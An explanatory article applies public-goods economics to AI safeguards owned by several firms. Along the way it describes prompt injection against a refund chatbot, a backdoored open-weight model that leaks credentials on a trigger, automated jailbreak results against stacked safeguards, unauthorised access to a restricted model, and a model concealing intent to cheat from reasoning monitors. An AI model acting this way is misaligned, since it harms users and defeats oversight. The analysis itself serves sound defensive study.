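# Safety systems with several owners: when the weakest safeguard sets the safety of the whole

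## Who owns the safeguards around a deployed AI product

A deployed AI product, such as the chat assistant on a shop's website, usually depends on several organisations. One company trains the model, another runs it on its servers, and others supply the filters, databases and payment systems. Each also owns some of the product's safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from a deployed system, such as safety training, a content filter, an access control or a usage monitor. Its owner is the organisation that decides how much effort to put into it and pays for it. All the safeguards around one product are its safeguard stack. Nobody controls the whole stack, so the product's safety depends on decisions that several organisations make separately, each with its own budget and reasons to spend more or less. Economists have studied such problems for decades, mostly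 under the name of public goods, and some of their tools apply to AI.

### A refund request, step by step

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) uses the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organisation provides the model, a second hosts it, a client developer adds guardrails and company knowledge, and the user's behaviour personalises it. Suppose an online kitchen appliance shop uses such a chatbot, and a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for the refund to go to a new bank card. Most people who write this are honest, but some have broken into somebody else's account, and a few paste in hidden commands to override the model's instructions, an attack called prompt injection.

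The message first reaches the application builder's software, which attaches a system prompt (the standing instructions for the model) and fetches the shop's returns policy for the model to use in its answer. The builder can reword the prompt, swap the documents or remove a check at any time, without the agreement of anyone else in the chain.

Next the program sends the message to a content filter, which a specialist supplier runs as an online service. This is a case of "AI as a Service". As Neumann and Singh describe it, a company offers a ready-to-use machine-learning component, and application developers submit inputs and get back predictions or classifications, often with no insight into how the component works. The filter may look like a single part to the builder, but it may contain a model, post-processing filters, a queue for human reviewers and a layer of customer settings. The supplier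 can retrain the model or change the score at which the filter blocks a message. The builder decides whether to call the filter and what to do when it raises a warning. So two owners decide how much effort to put into one filter, and even a very good filter achieves little if the builder ignores its warnings.

The cloud host then checks the builder's access key, caps the number of requests and routes the message to a server with a copy of the model. It can change the caps and the routing, or move the work to other machines.

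The developer trains the model to refuse some requests and, where it keeps control of the model, adds further safety layers and monitors accounts. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out that providers update weights (the numbers a model learns in training), safety layers and system prompts after release, while deployers change prompts and document collections. The system that a regulator inspects may therefore differ from the one that runs a week later.

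To refund the money, the model must call a payment service, which yet another company operates. This tool operator decides who may issue refunds, up to what amount, and whether the money can go to a card other than the one used to pay. Against a thief with a stolen account, the card rule probably matters more than anything in the chat. The stolen account and the injected command are separate routes to harm. The content filter may stop the injected command but does little against a thief who writes politely, whereas the card rule covers both routes. If AI agents choose their tools while they work, as Neumann and Singh expect, each request may involve a different set of owners.

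Before the reply reaches the user, it may go through a check of how well the shop's documents support it. In a medical example from Chaturvedi and colleagues, reference documents support three of the four claims in an answer, which gives a score of 0.75. The system sends the answer to a reviewer because the threshold is 0.85, but a threshold of 0.7 would let it go straight to the user. Somebody at the builder picks the threshold, and a stricter one makes more work for reviewers. The shop sets the refund policy and decides which cases an employee has to approve.

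Chaturvedi and colleagues sort the parties to such a system into four groups: providers of the model, integrators who build the application, deployers who put it into use, and overseers such as internal reviewers and regulators. Their more detailed table lists seven actors and, for most of them, the records others can use to hold them to account. The table below shows that list alongside the owners in the refund example.

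| Owner in the example | Safeguards it decides on | Nearest actor in Chaturvedi and colleagues | Records that actor can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Safety training, safety layers, account monitoring | Foundation-model provider | Model card, evaluation reports, risk disclosures |
| Cloud host | Access keys, request caps, routing | No row | None listed |
| Filter supplier | The classifier and its blocking score | No row; guardrails come under the application developer | None listed for the supplier |
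| Application builder | System prompt, documents, support check, use of the filter | Application developer | Application logs, design rationale, sources of retrieved text |
| Tool operator | Refund permissions and limits | No row; tools come under the application developer | None listed for the operator |
| Shop | Refund policy, approval by staff | Deploying organisation | Governance policy, allocation of roles, audit trails |

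Three of the six owners have no row of their own. That may be reasonable for a scheme about accountability, since the builder chose the filter and the payment tool and can fairly answer for those choices. Chaturvedi and colleagues do mention third-party interfaces and moderation layers among the dependencies that leave no single point of responsibility. But the missing rows matter a good deal for the question of effort, because the builder can produce a log of every verdict the filter returned and still has no say in how many engineers the supplier assigns to improving it. Industry guidance also tends to be divided by role. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has guidelines for application providers that cover user interactions, application-specific controls and end-user protection. In a separate document, it tells auditors of model providers to examine things like training-data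 licences and technical safeguards.

Separate ownership is a bigger problem when the parts depend on each other, as they often do. Neumann and Singh imagine a company chatbot for employees' mental health. A worker types that they feel overwhelmed, and a company database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A classifier from an outside supplier labels the case a crisis, and a language model then writes a crisis response. The worker ends up with a formal report on file after a moment of ordinary stress, though each part may have done roughly what its owner built it to do. A stricter definition of "crisis" in the classifier could have prevented this. The supplier could tighten or loosen that definition without consulting anyone, and the other owners generally see only the parts they manage.

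### When the developer publishes the weights

In the refund example, the developer keeps some control over the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and the builder can run them on its own machines. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), an October post on Microsoft's security blog, announced joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that do this. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance warns that the provider's safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". Anyone who holds the weights can alter or remove the model's safety behaviour, and the company that runs the model may have to supply controls that a provider would otherwise handle.

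When a developer releases a model's weights, the safety training goes with them, at least until somebody removes it, but account monitoring does not. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with Anthropic, which could ban and report accounts that misused its closed Claude models because it oversees the system they run on. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, adds that the developer cannot take a release back, and that when it repairs a flaw, the repair reaches only those downstream developers who choose to install it. The host of a closed model can give everyone the fix at once.

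Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are effectively meaningless. That may be close to the truth for a determined attacker, although Tse and colleagues note that the largest models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify. This reduces the number of potential attackers until somebody shares a copy with the safeguards removed. The appliance shop, however, has no wish to remove the safety training, and an unmodified model will still refuse much of what the developer trained it to refuse.

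The shop might weaken the model's safeguards by accident. Builders often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own material, and Tse and colleagues report that even ordinary, harmless training data can weaken its safety behaviour. According to the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance, merging or compressing models can do the same without affecting performance on everyday tasks. A builder who tests only whether the assistant still answers questions about kettles would therefore miss the damage.

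Open weights can also bring in owners whom the builder never chose, because somebody may have modified and repackaged the file before the builder downloaded it. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and one rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model inside a coding tool, it disclosed a project's credentials as soon as the trigger appeared. Behavioural tests are a poor defence against such backdoors because a tester would have to stumble on the trigger. Microsoft and NVIDIA therefore advise companies to check a cryptographic signature before they test anything, to confirm that the file is the one the developer published. If a model has no signature, the company should record that as an open risk.

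*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) sorts technical safeguards for these models by stage: selection of training data, training, evaluation, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. The developer can still put as much effort as it likes into the first three, but the last two fall largely to whoever runs a copy. A toolkit in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly separates measures inside the model, measures in the software around it, and procedures. Microsoft and NVIDIA want deployers to keep several layers of safeguards outside the model, including input filters, output moderation, rate limits and human oversight, partly because retrained weights may arrive well after a new threat does. Nearly all of these safeguards appeared in the refund example, but with an open-weight model the deployer has to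 pay for them. The deployer may also carry more of the legal risk, since Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that a company hosting such a model itself may get no indemnity from the provider.

Deployers can get some help with this from Model Risk Bench, a set of tools that NVIDIA developed with Microsoft and other partners and released in December 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the tools combine shared definitions of risk with evaluations and further training, so that developers can find a weakness and then measure whether a fix worked.

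Open-weight models also give the deployer more control. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, Hugging Face wanted to use AI in its investigation. CBS News reports that the guardrails on advanced closed models misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models. Because the guardrails belonged to someone else, Hugging Face could not adjust them to allow legitimate work. An organisation that runs its own model, filters and tools may own most of its stack. Open weights can therefore reduce the number of owners, if the deployer is able and willing to run all of these itself.

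### Effort, public goods and equilibrium

Effort, written x, means whatever an owner gives up for a safeguard, including money, staff time, delay and lost usefulness. For example, an owner who makes a filter so strict that it blocks too many honest refund requests loses customers.

Economists call something a public good when people can benefit from it without paying and one person's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Street lighting is the usual example. A product's safety works in much the same way for the owners of its stack. If no thief drains a customer's account through the assistant, the cloud host keeps its good reputation even if it spent nothing on safeguards, and the developer's reputation is no worse as a result. Each owner may therefore be tempted to let the others pay.

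An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium) is a set of choices in which no owner can gain by changing only its own choice. It need not be a good outcome, and the owners need not have agreed on it. The social optimum is the set of efforts that maximizes the owners' total benefit minus their total costs.

An equilibrium can be far from the best outcome for the owners as a group. Suppose another round of tests would cost the builder 3 and be worth 2 each to the builder, the host and the developer. The builder skips the tests because they would cost it more than it would gain. If only the builder can run them, this is an equilibrium, even though the tests would give the three owners a total benefit of 6 for a cost of 3. That total counts harm to customers only to the extent that it also hurts an owner, for instance through lost business or a lawsuit.

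One owner's effort can encourage or discourage another's, depending on how their safeguards interact. Their efforts are complements if more effort by one makes extra effort by the other more worthwhile. For example, the payment operator's log of odd refunds is of little use until the shop assigns somebody to read it, and a better log lets that person catch more. Efforts are substitutes if more effort by one owner makes extra effort by the other less worthwhile, as when two suppliers filter the same messages for the same attack and the first already catches nearly everything. The same two organisations' efforts can be complements on one route and substitutes on another.

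### A numerical example with three owners, and later a fourth

Three owners, A, B and C, each look after one safeguard in the same product. Each values a safe outcome at 10, in any currency, and a harmful one at 0. A pays 1 per unit of effort, B pays 2 and C pays 5. A could be a large developer that already has a testing team, and C a small tool operator that has to hire a consultant for every check.

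If x is the effort that counts, the probability of a safe outcome is

P(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

where e is about 2.718. With no effort the probability is 0. One unit brings it to about 0.63, two units to 0.86 and three to 0.95. Each further unit removes the same share of the remaining risk, about 63%, so the first units buy much more safety than later ones.

The words "the effort that counts" are there because the owners choose three separate efforts, x_A, x_B and x_C, and the structure of the stack determines how these combine into a single x. In a weakest-link system, for example, x is the smallest of the three. Every owner pays for its own effort in full, including any part that makes no difference to x. Owner A's net benefit is therefore

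10 × P(x) − 1 × x_A

and for B and C the last term becomes 2 × x_B and 5 × x_C. If x and x_A both equal 1, for instance, A gains about 6.3 from the improved odds, pays 1, and keeps 5.3. The social optimum is the set of efforts that makes the sum of the three net benefits as large as possible:

30 × P(x) − x_A − 2x_B − 5x_C

The example simplifies a good deal. Owners rarely have equal stakes, since a leak that ruins a small builder may barely affect a cloud host, and the cost of each further unit of effort seldom stays constant. The example also treats a unit of effort on a filter as comparable with a unit on a payment system, though no one could verify that. Finally, it assumes that harm is certain if nobody makes any effort, which is true of few products.

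The fourth owner, D, joins later with its own safeguard. D also values a safe outcome at 10 but pays 8 per unit of effort, so adding D raises the first term of the sum to 40 × P(x) and adds a cost of 8x_D.

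## When a stack is only as safe as its weakest safeguard

Suppose four safeguards block 99%, 95%, 90% and 60% of the attacks that reach them. A product with all four might let through two in five attacks or only two in 100,000, depending on which safeguards cover which routes and whether an attacker can choose the route.

### One safeguard on each route

Suppose the appliance shop can lose money in four ways, each with one safeguard. A criminal might try a leaked access key, which the cloud host's checks stop 99% of the time, or request a refund from a stolen account, which the payment operator's card rule stops 95% of the time. The criminal might also use hidden commands, which the content filter catches 90% of the time, or try to talk an employee into approving a false claim, which the shop's approval procedure prevents only 60% of the time.

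A criminal who knows these rates goes to the employee. The shop then escapes harm with probability 0.60, the lowest of the four rates. The other three rates don't affect this probability as long as they stay above 0.60.

Accidents don't choose their target in this way. If a hazard strikes one of the four routes at random, each with the same probability, the shop escapes with a probability of 0.86, the average of the four rates. A gang might instead try all four routes. If success on one has no bearing on success on another, the probability that every safeguard holds is the product of the rates:

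0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 ≈ 0.51

This is lower than the minimum because a gang that fails with the employee still has three more chances.

Now put the four safeguards on a single route, so that a hidden command has to get past all of them before it does any harm. This makes them redundant safeguards. If their failures are independent, meaning that a miss by one makes a miss by another no more likely, the share of attacks that gets through is

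0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.00002

The table compares the four layouts, and adds what the shop would gain from improving its weakest or its strongest safeguard.

| Layout | Rule | Chance of no harm | Weakest improves from 60% to 80% | Strongest improves from 99% to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate routes, attacker picks the best one | Minimum | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Separate routes, hazard strikes one at random | Average | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.862 |
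| Separate routes, attacker tries all of them | Product | 0.508 | 0.677 | 0.512 |
| One shared route, independent failures | One minus the product of the miss rates | 0.99998 | 0.99999 | 0.999998 |

When the safeguards are on separate routes, the shop gains more by improving the weakest one, whichever rule applies. When they share a route, it gains more by improving the strongest, because that upgrade cuts the safeguard's misses to a tenth, while upgrading the weakest only halves its misses. A company that mistakes one layout for the other may spend its money on the wrong upgrade.

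### When the minimum is the right rule

The minimum is exactly right for an attacker who knows every block rate, can reach every route, gets one attempt and would gain equally from any route. It can also be right when every route is attacked at once. Economists often use the example of a low-lying island where each family builds its own stretch of sea wall. The sea presses on the whole wall, but any tide high enough to top a tall stretch also tops the lowest one, so the lowest stretch alone determines whether the island floods. These failures are nested, and the shop's would be too if anyone able to beat the card rule could also fool the employee.

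If the failures are not nested and the attacker has several chances, the minimum overstates the system's safety. For a gang that tries all four routes, the chance of no harm could be as low as 0.44, if no two safeguards ever fail together. Repeated attempts on one route can be even worse: if calls to the employee succeed or fail independently, the approval procedure has only a 0.08 chance of holding through five. The shop may also have overlooked a route, such as a telephone line on which anyone can order a refund, and then the weakest safeguard on its list doesn't show how safe the shop is.

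The minimum is too pessimistic for random hazards, for redundant safeguards, and for attackers who don't know where the weak point is or can't reach it. It can also be wrong when some attacks yield more money than others. Suppose the employee can approve refunds of up to 50, while a thief with a stolen account could take 1,000. An attack through the employee earns the criminal 0.40 × 50 = 20 on average, and one through a stolen account earns 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. A criminal who cares only about money will therefore attack the safeguard that blocks 95% of attempts. Using the minimum then overestimates how often the shop loses money and underestimates how much it loses.

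Many real cases probably fall somewhere between the minimum and the average. For example, an attacker who finds the weakest route half the time, and otherwise picks at random, leaves the shop with a 0.73 chance of escaping harm. The economist Richard Cornes suggested a general way to describe such in-between cases in 1993, and Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, develop it. In a "weaker-link" system, low contributions count for more than high ones but do not settle the outcome alone. The formula combines the contributions g₁ to gₙ, with weights w₁ to wₙ, into a single level G:

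G = (w₁g₁^s + w₂g₂^s + … + wₙgₙ^s)^(1/s)

The exponent s controls how much the low contributions matter. If we use the shop's four block rates as the contributions and give each a weight of 1/4, G is 0.86, their average, at s = 1. It falls to 0.83 at s = −1, 0.69 at s = −10 and 0.62 at s = −50, and approaches the minimum of 0.60 as s falls further. A small improvement in the weakest safeguard raises G about 2.7 times as much as the same improvement in the strongest at s = −1, and almost 250 times as much at s = −10. G is an index, not the probability of any particular event, and choosing a realistic value of s would require data on how attackers behave.

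Owners influence block rates through the effort they put in. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three cases, in which reliability depends on the smallest effort (weakest link), the sum of all efforts (total effort) or the largest effort (best shot). All three can arise in the example with owners A, B and C. Suppose they put in 3, 2 and 1 units of effort, so that by the formula P(x) = 1 − e^(−x) their safeguards block 0.95, 0.86 and 0.63 of attacks. If the safeguards are on separate routes and the attacker picks the least protected one, only C's single unit counts, and the product is safe with a probability of 0.63. If they share a route and fail independently, the share of attacks that gets through is e^(−3) × e^(−2) × e^(−1) = e^(−6), or about 0.0025, so the total of 6 units counts. If they share a route but their failures are nested, so that whatever gets past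 A's safeguard also gets past the other two, only A's 3 units count.

### The case for redundancy

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, makes the usual case for several layers of protection, which is that if one fails, others "help prevent harm, limit consequences, or alert us". OpenAI has four layers: alignment (training the model to behave as intended), sandboxing (running it in a sealed-off environment), safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. During training, when OpenAI is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring, and it favours training frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI had learned from the break-in at Hugging Face that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

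This is a modest claim, since layers can help without being independent, and an alarm is useful even after some harm has occurred. Security guidance cited in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) goes further, recommending stacking on the grounds that different defences are likely to make uncorrelated mistakes. There is some reason to doubt this even for OpenAI's four layers. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and the company notes that a model is easier to monitor when it writes down its intention to cheat. A badly aligned model that also concealed its intentions could therefore defeat two layers for a single reason. A barrier that cuts off the network doesn't depend on what the model writes, so it should be less likely to fail together with the other layers.

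For two safeguards on the same route, Alotaibi and Ahmed give a formula for the share of attacks that gets past both. Write p₁ and p₂ for the shares that each one misses, and r for the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and positive if they tend to coincide:

share past both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Take a content filter that misses 5% of hidden commands and a model whose safety training misses 10%. If the misses are independent, 0.005 of the commands get past both, or one in 200. With a correlation of 0.3, the share is

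0.05 × 0.10 + 0.3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90) ≈ 0.025

or one in 40, five times as many. The safety training now fails on about half of the commands that the filter missed, rather than on a tenth of them. It is still worth having, as it halves the number that gets through, but anyone who assumed independence was expecting a tenfold reduction. At a correlation of about 0.69, the highest possible with these two miss rates, everything that beats the filter also beats the training and the second layer is useless.

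Two safeguards can miss the same attacks even when they are unrelated. Suppose that one attack in ten is hard to spot, and that two filters from unrelated suppliers each miss 55% of the hard attacks and 5% of the easy ones. Each filter then misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, 3.25% of all attacks get past both filters, and nearly all of these are hard ones. That is over three times the 1% a buyer would calculate by multiplying the overall rates.

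Backups can also change how much effort people make. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding them can therefore make a system less reliable.

### Seven safeguards, measured together

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how far real safeguards fail together. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, and ran an automated attack with 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. One safeguard was a guard model, a separate network that classifies messages and replies as safe or unsafe. Two probes read the model's internal activity, and two filters looked for unusual text. The other two were a system prompt that encouraged refusals and a procedure that ran several altered copies of each message and took a majority vote.

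With no safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model alone reduced this to 3%, and the voting procedure alone reduced it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no detectable difference. One of the probes blocked 89 of the 100 requests in their plain form but none of the versions the attack produced.

According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, people tend to confuse three questions about such a stack. The first is whether the same harmful requests get past two safeguards when the attacker adapts to each separately. The second is whether two safeguards miss the same message, which the correlation in the formula describes. The third is how often an attack beats the whole assembled stack. Answering one does not settle the others.

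Some requests are easy, and an attack tends to succeed on those whatever safeguard it faces, so Alotaibi and Ahmed needed a baseline to compare which requests got past each safeguard. They used the correlation between two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model, which averaged 0.620. For the fifteen pairs of safeguards without the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Only five pairs were above the baseline, by at most 0.026, and the baseline itself varied from 0.564 to 0.658 depending on which two runs they compared. So there is no evidence that any two of these safeguards share a special weakness.

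The safeguards are still not independent, since a correlation of around 0.6 is far from zero. Most of the overlap came from the requests. After Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request, the average correlation fell from 0.585 to 0.171. This is rather discouraging for a builder who hopes to get independent failures by buying from different suppliers, because a new supplier doesn't make the hard cases easier. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110, mainly because the guard model blocked almost everything, leaving few failures to correlate.

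In the shared-message test, every safeguard received the same 800 attack messages. The guard model blocked 786, one probe blocked 30 and one filter blocked 7. The other probe and the other filter blocked none, so their correlation was 1. A high correlation may therefore mean only that neither safeguard is blocking anything. To check for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend always running the unprotected model on the same messages.

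The assembled stacks did worse than the separate results suggested. In the table, the computed figure is the share of requests that got past every member when the attack was run against each one alone. Llama-2, another small model from 2023, refuses harmful requests much more readily than Vicuna.

| Stack | Attack success computed from the members | Measured when assembled | Strongest member alone |
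|---|---|---|---|
| Six safeguards without the guard model, Vicuna | 0.473 | 0.573 | 0.647 |
| All seven, Vicuna | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| Six safeguards without the guard model, Llama-2 | 0.013 | 0.063 | 0.053 |

On Vicuna, 64.7% of attacks succeeded against the best of six safeguards alone. Combining all six should have reduced this to 47.3%, but it fell only to 57.3%, less than half the expected improvement. (Multiplying the six safeguards' individual rates, as if they were independent, would give about 14%, but this counts the model's own refusals six times.) Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger safeguard alone. With all seven safeguards, too few attacks succeeded for the differences to be meaningful.

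They attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Some safeguards change what the model reads or how it replies, so the next safeguard receives different input from what it was tested on. In a stack with several owners, every supplier could report an accurate block rate and the builder's calculation would still be too favourable.

The extra layers also made the model much less useful. Unprotected Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests, and with the guard model alone it refused 26. The safeguards' separate results implied that the full stack would refuse 60, but it refused 83, including 23 that Vicuna had not refused with any single safeguard. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398.

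On a single route, these stacks were roughly as safe as their strongest safeguard, which is close to the best-shot case. But the strongest safeguard against one attack may be poor against another. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to a different kind of attack, with about a thirtieth of the search effort, the guard model let through 19% instead of 3%. One of the text filters stopped every message from one type of attack and none from another. Each kind of attack is in effect a separate route, and a stack with seven layers may have only one working safeguard on each. If the attacker can choose the kind of attack, the stack is again only as safe as its least protected route.

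It's uncertain how much of this applies to current products. Both models are old and have only about seven billion weights, and the attacks were single messages rather than long conversations or commands hidden in documents. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weakly protected model because nobody can measure whether safeguards fail together if they hardly ever fail. On Llama-2, the full stack stopped all 300 attempts. An automated grader classified attacks as successes or failures, and its verdict changed in 4.7% of repeated checks. That is far too little to explain the guard model's effect, but it could obscure the differences among the other six. Still, the gap between computed and measured safety had the same direction on both models wherever enough attacks succeeded to allow a comparison.

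### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

Access to a restricted model is a fairly clear case of separate routes, since an outsider needs only one way in. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release because the model could find and exploit software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and around 40 other organisations received access for defensive work. A small group of outsiders got in on the same day through a third-party vendor's environment. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later.

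Anthropic chose who could use the model and controlled access to its own systems. The vendor was responsible for its own environment and the people working in it, and each partner was responsible for its own staff and machines. The Next Web places the failure in the gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's. Even excellent security at a partner bank could not block a route through another company's environment.

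Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems. If so, the other routes stayed secure, but the outsiders wanted to use the model, and the vendor's environment was enough for that.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of that investigation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concerns four different cases, in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. An outside partner had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the cyber safeguards in Anthropic's released products, so those safeguards were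 not there as a backup when the isolation failed.

The minimum rule fits the Mythos case fairly well, although the group probably did not compare some fifty organisations to find the weakest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that one member was an Anthropic contractor, so the group may have used the route within its reach. Monitoring how people used the model through the vendor could have given Anthropic a second safeguard on that route. Whatever monitoring existed had not ended the access by the time of Bloomberg's report, even though the group had used the model regularly since the first day. The group reportedly carried out no cyberattacks, so monitoring only for harmful use might have found nothing to flag.

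David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies and a leak "was bound to happen". The programme had grown to roughly 200 organisations by late May, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*.

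## How much effort each owner chooses

In a weakest-link system, an owner that does more than the least active owner spends extra effort without making anyone safer. Each owner therefore has reason to do no more than the least active of the others. If one safeguard is expensive, its owner may do little, which gives all the others reason to do little too. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, worked this out for public goods in general, and Varian applied it to the reliability of computer systems.

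### Matching the weakest owner

Take an owner that values a safe outcome at v and pays c per unit of effort. Write x for its own effort and m for the lowest effort among the other owners. Its net benefit is

v × P(min(x, m)) − c × x

If x is above m, the effort beyond m costs money without making a safe outcome more likely, so the owner does better to cut back to m. If x is below m, the owner's own safeguard is the weakest. A little more effort then brings v × P′(x) per unit, where P′(x) is the rate at which the probability of a safe outcome rises with effort. The owner gains by adding effort as long as v × P′(x) exceeds c. Since P′(x) falls as x rises, there is a level at which the owner would stop if its own safeguard alone decided the outcome. This level is its willing effort. The owner's best choice is the smaller of m and its willing effort.

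In the example with A, B and C, P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so P′(x) = e^(−x) and willing effort is

ln(v / c)

or zero if c is greater than v. (*A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (2015) uses the same curve for a network whose attacker takes over the least protected computer.) With a stake of 10 and costs of 1, 2 and 5, willing effort is ln 10 = 2.30 for A, ln 5 = 1.61 for B and ln 2 = 0.69 for C.

Suppose each owner puts in 0.30. No owner gains by adding effort, because the other two safeguards stay at 0.30, or by cutting it, because even C would lose about 7.4 in expected benefit for every 5 it saved. So 0.30 is an equilibrium, as is every other equal level from 0 to 0.69. Above 0.69, C cuts back and the other two reduce their effort to match. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) proves this for any number of unequal participants and for a broad range of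 benefit and cost curves.

The table shows what each owner keeps, after paying for its effort, when all three make the same effort.

| Effort by each owner | Chance of a safe outcome | A keeps | B keeps | C keeps | Total | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 0.26 | 2.29 | 1.99 | 1.09 | 5.38 | Yes |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 4.31 | 3.61 | 1.53 | 9.45 | Yes, the highest |
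| 1.32 | 0.73 | 6.01 | 4.69 | 0.72 | 11.43 | No |
| 1.61 | 0.80 | 6.39 | 4.78 | −0.05 | 11.12 | No |
| 2.30 | 0.90 | 6.70 | 4.39 | −2.51 | 8.58 | No |

Up to 0.69, all three owners gain from every increase. In a correction to the original article, Hirshleifer (1985) compares the range beyond that point to a contract curve, where one party can gain only at another's expense. Here the range runs from 0.69, where C's net benefit peaks, to 2.30, where A's peaks.

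Hirshleifer and Varian both expect the owners to settle at the highest equilibrium, because everyone prefers it. That seems reasonable for three firms that talk to each other, but the model doesn't guarantee it. An owner that expects another to stop at 0.30 does best to stop there too. Economists call this doubt about what others will do strategic uncertainty. Varian finds that it disappears if the owners commit publicly, one after another. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) proposes that the players commit to rules instead of amounts. The most notable rule is to match the lowest contribution among the others, which keeps a player from spending more than the weakest one does.

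Even the best equilibrium gives the product only a 0.50 chance of a safe outcome. Raising the effort x on every safeguard costs the three owners 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 per unit and brings them 30 × e^(−x) per unit. Their combined payoff is highest where these are equal, at x = ln(30/8) ≈ 1.32, which gives a 0.73 chance of a safe outcome. Varian shows that when all owners have the same stake, this optimum depends on their average cost, which is 2.67 here, while the best equilibrium depends on the highest cost, which is 5. If their costs are also equal, the optimum and the best equilibrium are the same, however many owners there are.

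A and B cannot narrow the gap by working harder on their own safeguards. If A raised its effort to the full 2.30 it is willing to make, the chance of a safe outcome would stay at 0.50 and A would keep 2.70 instead of 4.31. B would lose 1.83 by raising its effort to 1.61. A tool that halved A's costs would also leave the chance of a safe outcome at 0.50, whereas one that halved C's costs would raise it to 0.75. If C runs the payment tool, cheaper testing for such tools would improve the product's safety more than another advance in model testing.

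### When one owner does all the work

Owners behave differently when their efforts add up, as on a shared route with independent failures. A brings the total effort to 2.30. At that point, another unit would give B a benefit of about 1 at a cost of 2, so B does nothing, and C does nothing either. B and C each keep 9, while A keeps 6.70. Varian finds that, in general, the owner with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does everything and the others free ride.

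In a best-shot system, where only the largest effort counts, one owner again makes all the effort. Varian treats this case as equivalent to the total-effort case and expects that owner to be A. But the example has a second equilibrium, in which B puts in 1.61 and A puts in nothing. A then keeps 8, and would keep only 6.70 if it took over from B.

| System | Effort in equilibrium | Safety in equilibrium | Social optimum | Safety at the optimum |
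|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 0.69 by each owner | 0.50 | 1.32 by each owner | 0.73 |
| Total effort | 2.30 by A alone | 0.90 | 3.40 by A alone | 0.97 |
| Best shot | 2.30 by A alone, or 1.61 by B alone | 0.90 or 0.80 | 3.40 by A alone | 0.97 |

Hirshleifer concluded that underprovision tends to be milder in weakest-link systems than when contributions add up, and more severe in best-shot systems. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, report experiments that strongly confirm the corresponding prediction about free riding. In the example, however, the weakest-link equilibrium is much further from its optimum than the total-effort one because the owners' costs are unequal. If all three owners had a cost of 1 per unit, the weakest-link equilibrium would be exactly optimal, and the total-effort equilibrium would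 still be 1.10 units short. Hirshleifer's conclusion is therefore fairly comforting for a stack of similar firms, but much less so for one that joins a frontier developer to a small contractor.

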